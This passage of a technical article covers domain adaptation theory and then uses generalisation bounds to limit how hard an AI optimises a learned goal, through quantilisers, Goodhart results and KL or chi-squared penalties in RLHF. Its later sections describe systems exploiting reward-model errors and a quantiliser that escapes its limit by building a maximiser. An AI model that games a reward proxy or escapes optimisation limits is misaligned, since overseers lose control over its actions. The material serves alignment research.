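Moving the target inputs down by 1 reduces the measured part of the bound from 1 to 0, but λ rises by 1, so the full bound does not improve. The flipped version also has a measured part of 0, and it makes no errors. An algorithm without target labels has no basis for choosing between the two.

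Ignoring the target data would have been safer than the bad alignment. An interval that fits the source data must start at −1/2 but can end anywhere above 0. Its target risk is between 0 and 1/2, depending on where it ends.

### Information lost in the features

Johansson and colleagues give a more natural example, in which an algorithm chooses between two input variables. The label is 1 if the second variable is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. But a classifier trained on the source data is wrong on every target example if it uses the first variable, and right on every one if it uses the second.

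The rule that connects inputs to labels is the same in both domains here, but the relation between features and labels changes because the features no longer identify the input. Suppose a representation merges two inputs, A with label 1 and B with label 0. If A makes up 90% of the merged examples in the source domain but only 10% in the target domain, predicting 1 is wrong 10% of the time in the source domain and 90% of the time in the target domain.

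Johansson and colleagues derive a bound with a separate term for this loss. The term is zero if the representation is invertible, that is, if the input can be recovered from the features. Otherwise it depends on target labels, so nobody can observe it. They suggest penalising features from which a second network cannot reconstruct the input. But a completely invertible representation would preserve everything that distinguishes the domains, so it would not be domain-invariant.

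### When label proportions differ

Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment must cause errors when some labels are more common in one domain than in the other. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the KL divergence. Write J for the distance between the label distributions of the two domains and K for the distance between their feature distributions. With two classes, and if J is at least K,

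source risk + target risk ≥ ½ (J − K)².

The proof has four steps:

1. The predictions depend only on the features, so the distributions of predictions in the two domains are at most K apart.
2. In each domain, the distance between the true labels and the predicted labels is at most the square root of the risk.
3. By the triangle inequality, J is at most K plus the square roots of the two risks.
4. The sum of two square roots is at most the square root of twice the sum, which gives the result.

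If half the source examples and 90% of the target examples are positive, this gives a combined source and target risk of at least 7% for perfectly aligned features. A simpler argument raises that minimum to 40%. When features are perfectly aligned, a classifier predicts the same share of positives in both domains. The gaps between that share and the true shares, 50% and 90%, add up to at least 40 percentage points, and the risk in each domain is at least as large as its gap.

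In the one-dimensional example, half the labels are positive in both domains, so the lower bound is zero even though the risks add up to 1. Matching label proportions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for perfect alignment to work. The theorem also does not imply that alignment is worse than no adaptation, since a network trained only on the source domain may have an even higher target risk.

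### Target accuracy during training

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairings of the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digits occur in different proportions. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

The decline was larger when they made the proportions more unequal. In one experiment on distinguishing zeros from ones, they removed 70% of the zeros from the source data only. If the two digits were equally common at first, zeros then made up 23% of the source examples and 50% of the target examples. With perfect alignment, the two risks would add up to at least 27 percentage points.

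These curves are weaker evidence than they look, because a network can also lose target accuracy by overfitting the source domain. Ganin and colleagues had seen target accuracy decline slightly on Office, a collection of photographs of office objects. The decline became much larger when they switched off the domain classifier, so alignment was reducing it. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy without adaptation only as a single value, not over the course of training, so their plots cannot distinguish overfitting from alignment as the cause. However, the decline was larger with unequal proportions, which suggests that alignment caused part of it.

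Johansson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping all ten MNIST digits in the source domain and removing more and more digits from the target domain. The source data still covered everything in the target, so ordinary training on the source should have worked well. DANN became steadily worse as they removed digits. If the target has no zeros, perfect alignment forces some other target digits to take on the features of source zeros. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when only a few digits were missing, but eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

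They then kept DANN's features and trained a new label predictor on them with target labels. It was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target domain. The features still contained the information needed to classify target images, but the predictor trained on the source used it wrongly. This is consistent with a large λ, since λ measures how well a single predictor can do on both domains together. Similarly, a predictor trained on target labels would make no mistakes in the one-dimensional example.

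### Measuring λ on learned features

Researchers can measure λ on benchmarks that include target labels the training method does not use. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) did this in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, for a task with synthetic source images and real target images. They fitted a new classifier to the features of each of three trained networks, using labels from both domains. The combined error was substantially higher with features from DANN and another adversarial method than with features from an ordinary ResNet-50. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) also found a larger combined error with DANN.

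Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, traced the problem to the directions in which the features vary. A few dominant directions carry most of what transfers between domains. Adversarial training favours these and suppresses many weaker directions that help to separate the classes. Chen and colleagues penalised the dominant directions, which made the others relatively stronger and significantly improved accuracy.

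A model with a larger λ can still be better, because reducing the distance between domains can improve accuracy by more than the loss of information reduces it. On Office-31, a standard version of the office photographs, Liu and colleagues report an average target accuracy of 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 82.7% for DANN.

A model can also improve without a smaller distance between domains. Ganin and colleagues compared methods on Amazon reviews, where the domains are four types of product. An existing method, mSDA, learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted versions. The product types were easier to tell apart using these features than using the raw text, but the features raised an ordinary network's average accuracy over twelve tasks from 76.1% to 80.3%. DANN reduced the distance, but its average on the raw text was only 76.3%. Applying DANN to the mSDA features gave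 the best result, 81.3%.

### How strongly to align

The weight on the domain loss determines how much label information a network loses as its features are aligned. *Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias* (2020) varied this weight for a classifier of particle collisions. With a weight of zero, the features differed clearly between the domains. With a weight of 20, they agreed very closely, but the classifier was worse at separating signal from background.

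*Geometric Understanding of Discriminability and Transferability for Visual Domain Adaptation* (2024) analyses a model of this trade-off in which one objective aligns the domains and another separates the classes. The two can balance as long as the alignment objective has at most 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times the weight of the separation objective. Above that ratio, class separation suffers, and with alignment alone the classes overlap completely.

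In practice, one has to choose the weight without target labels. For some of their experiments, Ganin and colleagues used "reverse validation". They trained a classifier on the source domain and used it to label the target examples. They then trained a second classifier on those labels, treating the target as the source, and measured its error on the real source labels. This can detect features that have lost the information about the classes, but not a consistent swap. In the one-dimensional example, the first classifier would mislabel every target example. The second would learn from these labels and classify every source example correctly, so reverse validation would give the bad alignment a perfect score.

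### Relaxing the alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, warn that minimising source risk and distance can increase λ without limit, for example when label proportions change. Their method relaxes the requirement that feature distributions be equal, allowing any set of features to be up to 1 + β times as common in the target domain as in the source. If positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, a β of 0.8 is enough to permit a perfect classifier, because 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Source features may also be absent from the target, so digits missing from the target no longer force a bad match.

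Another approach reweights the source examples so that the label proportions match before alignment. In the same example, positives would get a weight of 1.8 and negatives a weight of 0.2. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates such weights and adds them to existing methods. This improved accuracy, with the largest gains where the proportions differed most. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) combines reweighting with a procedure that matches groups of target examples to source classes.

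The guarantee of Tachet des Combes and colleagues assumes that examples with the same label have the same feature distribution in both domains. In the one-dimensional example, the flipped alignment meets this condition and the bad one does not, but checking this requires target labels. Relaxing the alignment requirement does not rule out the bad alignment, because it already satisfies the stricter requirement that the overall feature distributions be equal.

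### Putting the missing term back

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the cross-domain error, which is the smaller of two errors, that of the true source rule in the target domain and that of the true target rule in the source domain. For the bad alignment it is 1, so the new bound correctly allows a target risk of 1. The cross-domain error is easier to interpret than λ but, like λ, it depends on the target labels.

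Researchers often turn such a term into an objective by using pseudo-labels, a model's own predictions for the target examples. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) use them in *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* to minimise an estimate of the cross-domain error. They start with the target examples whose pseudo-labels seem most reliable and gradually add the others. Their method outperformed the alternatives on 16 of 24 tasks.

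Park and colleagues replace λ in their bound with an estimate of the model's error on both domains combined, which they compute using pseudo-labels. But the full bound then also includes the error rate of the pseudo-labels, which cannot be measured either. If the pseudo-labels come from the source classifier in the bad alignment, every measured term is zero and the error rate of the pseudo-labels is 1.

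Pseudo-labels can still help when the initial predictions are mostly right. Their error rate is also easier to reason about than λ, because one can look for evidence about it, for example by checking whether the target examples form clear clusters that match the predicted classes.

Liu and colleagues instead keep the features fixed, which also keeps λ fixed, and train only the classifier. They create artificial examples between the two domains and train the classifier to give consistent predictions on them. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Structurally Regularized Deep Clustering* (2020) describes a method that uses clusters in the target data and does not explicitly align the domains. It outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks, so such alignment is not necessary for good adaptation.

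### Balanced features for estimating treatment effects

Estimating the effect of a medical treatment involves a similar problem. Records show what happened to patients who took a drug, but not what would have happened without it. Predicting how untreated patients would have responded to the drug requires learning from treated patients, who may differ from them. The treated patients are the source domain and the untreated patients are the target domain.

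In 2016, Uri Shalit, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag published a bound on the error in estimating a treatment's effect on individual patients. The bound motivates learning "balanced" features, which have similar distributions in treated and untreated patients. Johansson and colleagues point out that the bound requires an invertible representation. An ordinary neural network may not be invertible, and if it isn't, balancing can remove information that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

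Suppose equal numbers of younger and older patients have an illness:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Older | 90% | 50% | 40% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both age groups. If age is the only recorded difference between treated and untreated patients, features that exclude age are perfectly balanced. But 54% of the treated patients recover, compared with 76% of the untreated, so a model without age would estimate that the drug lowers recovery by 22 points.

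Fitting the observed outcomes only weakly protects against this error. Nine in ten treated patients are older and nine in ten untreated are younger, so age adds little to the predictions within each treatment group. Leaving it out raises the mean squared error by only about 6% among the treated and 9% among the untreated, and a moderate reward for balance could outweigh that increase. Balancing is unnecessary here because each age group contains both treated and untreated patients. Comparing them within each age group gives the correct effect of 10 points.

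## Using a bound to limit how hard an AI system optimises a learned goal

Nobody can write down everything people value as a formula, so developers often train an AI system to estimate it from examples, such as plans people have rated. The system can then search for plans that score highly on the estimate. But a wide search also finds plans whose scores are wrongly high, just as a search for low training error finds models that fit the training data by chance.

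Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious kind of search in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, draws a plan at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the plans people would make, instead of looking for the single best plan. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

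A generalisation bound on the learned estimate can help to choose q. The bound then limits how hard the system pursues another objective.

### Why the error grows by at most 1/q

Let ε be a limit on the average error of the estimate over the base distribution, where the error for each plan is the absolute difference between its estimated and true value. A quantiliser keeps plans with a total probability of q and discards the rest. To make the probabilities add up to one again, it multiplies each remaining one by 1/q. The average error over the selected plans is therefore

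(1/q) × (the part of the base average that comes from the selected plans) ≤ ε/q.

The inequality holds because errors are never negative, so the selected plans cannot contribute more than the whole average.

With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2 for q = 0.1 and 2 for q = 0.01. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the second limit is vacuous. The worst case can arise when the estimate is exactly right about 98% of plans but gives the highest scores to the other 2%, which are worthless. A fifth of the top 10% are then worthless, and so is everything in the top 1%.

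The true value of the selected plans is, on average, at least their estimated value minus ε/q. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives:

| q | Average estimated value | Limit on average error | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | None |

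The guarantee is best at q = √(2ε), which is 0.2 here.

### Choosing q from a generalisation bound

A later proposal on an AI alignment forum takes ε from a generalisation bound. In its full version, the system learns a probability distribution over the value of each plan, and the bound limits the average negative log probability of the true value. This loss can be negative, so the proposal adds a constant C to keep it non-negative. If the bound is B, the corresponding limit for the selected plans is (B + C)/q. The system then chooses the distribution over plans with the best worst case across all value functions that satisfy this limit.

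If the limit is on the average absolute error, the best distribution over plans is always a quantiliser, as Taylor had already shown. If the limit is on the log loss, the best distribution sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring plans, because their estimated values are too uncertain.

A loose bound makes the system more cautious. The proposal's toy examples assume a bound more than ten times the true average loss, a ratio based on a published certificate for a digit classifier. In the table's example, a tenfold overestimate would raise ε to 0.2 and the best q to about 0.63. The plans would then have an average true value of at least 0.65, compared with at least 0.80 if the bound were exact.

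Even an exact ε can lead to the wrong q, because the slack in ε/q may vary with q. If high-scoring plans had no larger errors than others, the average error would be at most 0.02 for every q. The true value would then be at least 0.975 at q = 0.01, but optimising the bound gives q = 0.2, where the true value is only guaranteed to be at least 0.88 under the same assumption. This is the same problem of uneven slack as in model selection, although here it leads to too little optimisation.

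The simplest way to get the bound is to test the estimate on held-out plans. If the average error on 1,000 of them is 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of about 0.059 with 95% confidence. Keeping the average error below 0.2 then requires a q of about 0.3 instead of 0.1. A q of one in a million would require an ε of 0.0000002, which would take about 15 million rated plans without an error to establish.

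### What the guarantee assumes

Above all, the plans used to calculate the bound must come from the same distribution as the plans the system chooses from. If people rated human plans but the system samples from an AI model that imitates humans, the two distributions may differ. If some plans are up to k times as common in the model as in the rated data, the limit rises to kε/q. There is no limit for plans that never occur in the data, a problem that domain adaptation also faces.

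The ratings must also reflect what people value. If raters consistently overlook the same harm, the estimate can match their ratings perfectly and still give harmful plans high scores.

The guarantee covers average error, so it allows rare disasters. With q = 0.1, a plan that has a one in a million chance of being chosen under the base distribution can have a chance of up to one in 100,000. This is safe enough only if disasters are rare enough under the base distribution.

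Finally, q has to apply to whole plans. A system that takes five actions and draws each from the top 10% of options for that step can make a sequence 100,000 times as likely as before. Under the proposal, the system would instead sample each action from a distribution that accounts for the complete plan, so that the overall limit still holds.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics of quantilisers had asked where the base distribution and the cut-off would come from. The proposal gets the base distribution by imitating humans and uses the bound to set the cut-off, q. This works only if some human plans are good enough. If just one in a million would solve the problem, a safe q may be too large for the quantiliser to find it.

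A bound from held-out plans does not depend on classical learning theory, so it avoids another critic's objection that this theory wrongly predicts overfitting in neural networks.

A more basic objection is that any system searching for high scores will look for flaws in whatever does the scoring. The proposal's author replied that every useful agent must do something equivalent internally. The critics disagreed, saying that an agent can use evaluations to make decisions without having a high score as its final aim.

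A quantiliser might also choose a plan that involves building a maximiser, which would remove the limit. The author suggested penalising plans that gain much more power than expected, while a commenter thought quantilisers could be designed to avoid the problem. The author acknowledges that limiting a system's abilities also gives people a commercial reason to bypass the limit, and neither suggestion removes that reason.

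### When further optimisation stops helping

The ε/q limit allows for the worst possible pattern of errors. With more assumptions about the errors, one can work out what happens as q approaches zero. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and neither the true value nor the error has an upper limit. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise.

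In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, nearly all the highest scores come from extreme errors. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected plans then returns to that of the base distribution. If the error instead has a very light tail, the average true value rises without limit.

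The second result requires the error to be independent of the true value. In one of the paper's examples, true values follow a standard bell curve. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 have errors drawn from a bell curve twice as wide, and other plans have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But the highest scores come from mediocre plans with large errors, so the average true value of the selected plans falls back to zero.

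*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and studies two cases. In the first, the true value and the error both follow bell curves, with more variance in the true value. The average true value of the selected plans then keeps rising with the cut-off. If the variances are 2 and 1 and the true value and error are uncorrelated, this average approaches two thirds of the cut-off. The correlation between score and true value among the selected plans falls to zero, but this does no harm, so the paper calls the effect benign.

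In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is low. With a suitable scale, the error exceeds m with probability 1/m^k. Among plans that score above a high cut-off m, the average true value is also about 1/m^k, compared with 1 in the base distribution. Selection therefore lowers the average true value, which the paper calls strong Goodhart. At a cut-off of 100, the average is about 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for k = 3, so a lighter tail makes the result worse.

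That comparison depends on using the same cut-off score for both tails. A score above 100 is a hundred times rarer for k = 3 than for k = 2. If we instead select the top millionth in each case, the average true value is about one millionth in both. A quantiliser fixes the fraction selected rather than the score, so the lighter tail is no worse for it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will become harmful, because that depends on the tail of an error that nobody can fully measure. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They also consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for real systems, but the theorems do not establish this. Using a quantiliser requires knowing only the average error over the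 base distribution, not the tail.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Developers would not need to limit optimisation if they could specify the goal precisely enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that such precision can require an impractical amount of information. They model a very capable system that knows how the world works and maximises a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes.

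A robot that acts at random will probably just fall over. But a very capable robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world to get it, with disastrous results. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a value below some threshold v between these two levels. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × KL(v‖u)

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is slightly above the value that comes from maximising an unrelated reward, and KL(v‖u) is the divergence between coins with probabilities v and u. The number p is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes are unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

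With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number for a realistic coding agent. They suggest that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of them. For the formula to give a minimum that large, u would have to be extremely small.

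The theorem also assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent. A second version allows outcomes within a known group to share a reward, but it still assumes independence between groups. Learning from human feedback relies on generalising from rated examples to new ones, and the independence assumption rules out much of that generalisation.

A further result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns weaker optimisation. The objective rewards a high proxy value but penalises KL divergence from the best policies available without any information about the world or the goal. If some of those policies turn out to be better than others, then some proxy and some strength of optimisation will improve on them, however few bits the designer can provide. The theorem does not show how to find that strength, and the improvement may be tiny.

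### The KL penalty in preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already uses a similar penalty. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and training then adjusts the language model π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage. The penalty is meant to keep the answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate.

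A quantiliser has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution, or about 2.3 for q = 0.1, but it also limits how much more likely any single plan can become. The KL penalty limits only an average, so a model can make a rare answer many times more likely with little increase in the penalty, as long as the answer remains rare.

Kwa and colleagues use this to construct their counterexample. Suppose an answer from π₀ has a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new model gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before:

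| Reward threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The average reward rises by 15 each time while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards are errors, the answers are hardly any better on average. With a light-tailed reward that exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same change at t = 10,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

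The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward would rule them out, although it can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one if both reach the cap.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same KL divergence, a quantiliser could select the top 1 in about 600,000 answers, which would raise the reward far more.

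These tests do not rule out rarer extremes, and light-tailed rewards are not enough to make optimisation safe. Earlier experiments had found that too much optimisation against small reward models made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the reward models' errors depend on the quality of the answers.

### A chi-squared penalty derived from a bound

The KL penalty does not directly measure how much a reward model's error can grow when the language model changes. The chi-squared divergence does. Let w be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and let C be the average of w² under π₀, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the inequality that connects them:

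average error under π ≤ √( C × mean squared error under π₀ ).

The average error under π is the average of w times the error under π₀, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the rest.

For a quantiliser, C is 1/q. If the root-mean-square error is 0.02, the limit for q = 0.01 is 0.2, a tenth of the earlier limit of 2. But a root-mean-square error of 0.02 is a stronger assumption than an average error of 0.02. In the example where the estimate is completely wrong about 2% of plans, the average error is 0.02 but the root-mean-square error is about 0.14.

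Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn the inequality into a training objective. Write s for the root-mean-square error. For any β > 0, s√C is at most βC + s²/(4β), so

average true reward ≥ average estimated reward − βC − s²/(4β).

The last term does not depend on the language model. Maximising the estimated reward minus βC therefore maximises a lower limit on the true reward. (People's comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the full proof measures everything relative to π₀.)

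In the heavy-tailed example, C is about 1 million in the first row and 100 million in the second, so this penalty rises while the KL divergence falls towards zero. This penalty still fails when the tails are even heavier. If the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, the reward's mean square is infinite, and the chi-squared divergence for the same construction also falls towards zero.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Where DPO uses log w, their method, χPO, uses w + log w, which combines the KL and chi-squared penalties. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the KL penalty alone can let an answer become about 485 million (e²⁰) times as likely. The combined penalty limits this to around 21 times, apart from a constant factor.

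One of their examples has four possible answers, two of them so rare that 1,000 comparisons have about a 14% chance of including neither. The learned reward may then confuse the good rare answer with the bad one. With β = 0.05, the two penalties give:

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Probability before | After, KL only | After, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.4% |
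| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |

A stronger KL penalty also helps. At β = 0.15, the acceptable answer has a 94% probability, but raising β much further makes the common bad answer likely again.

χPO has a proven bound on how far the trained model's true reward can fall below that of any other model. The bound depends on how well the data cover the other model's answers, and does not require coverage of every possible model. However, it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities unknown in advance. In practice, β is tuned, so the objective again acts as a regulariser and does not guarantee the model's true reward.

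Later theoretical work has taken up the idea. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) shows how to use the combined penalty when people also give numerical ratings. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of penalties that includes KL, and describes KL as too weak to make training robust.

Huang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test, training a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The table shows the percentage of the model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

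| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the first row, which uses the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared term helped much more when training went on too long or the penalty was too weak. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, since χPO adds a second penalty, which keeps it closer to the original model. The test therefore suggests that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen setting, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.
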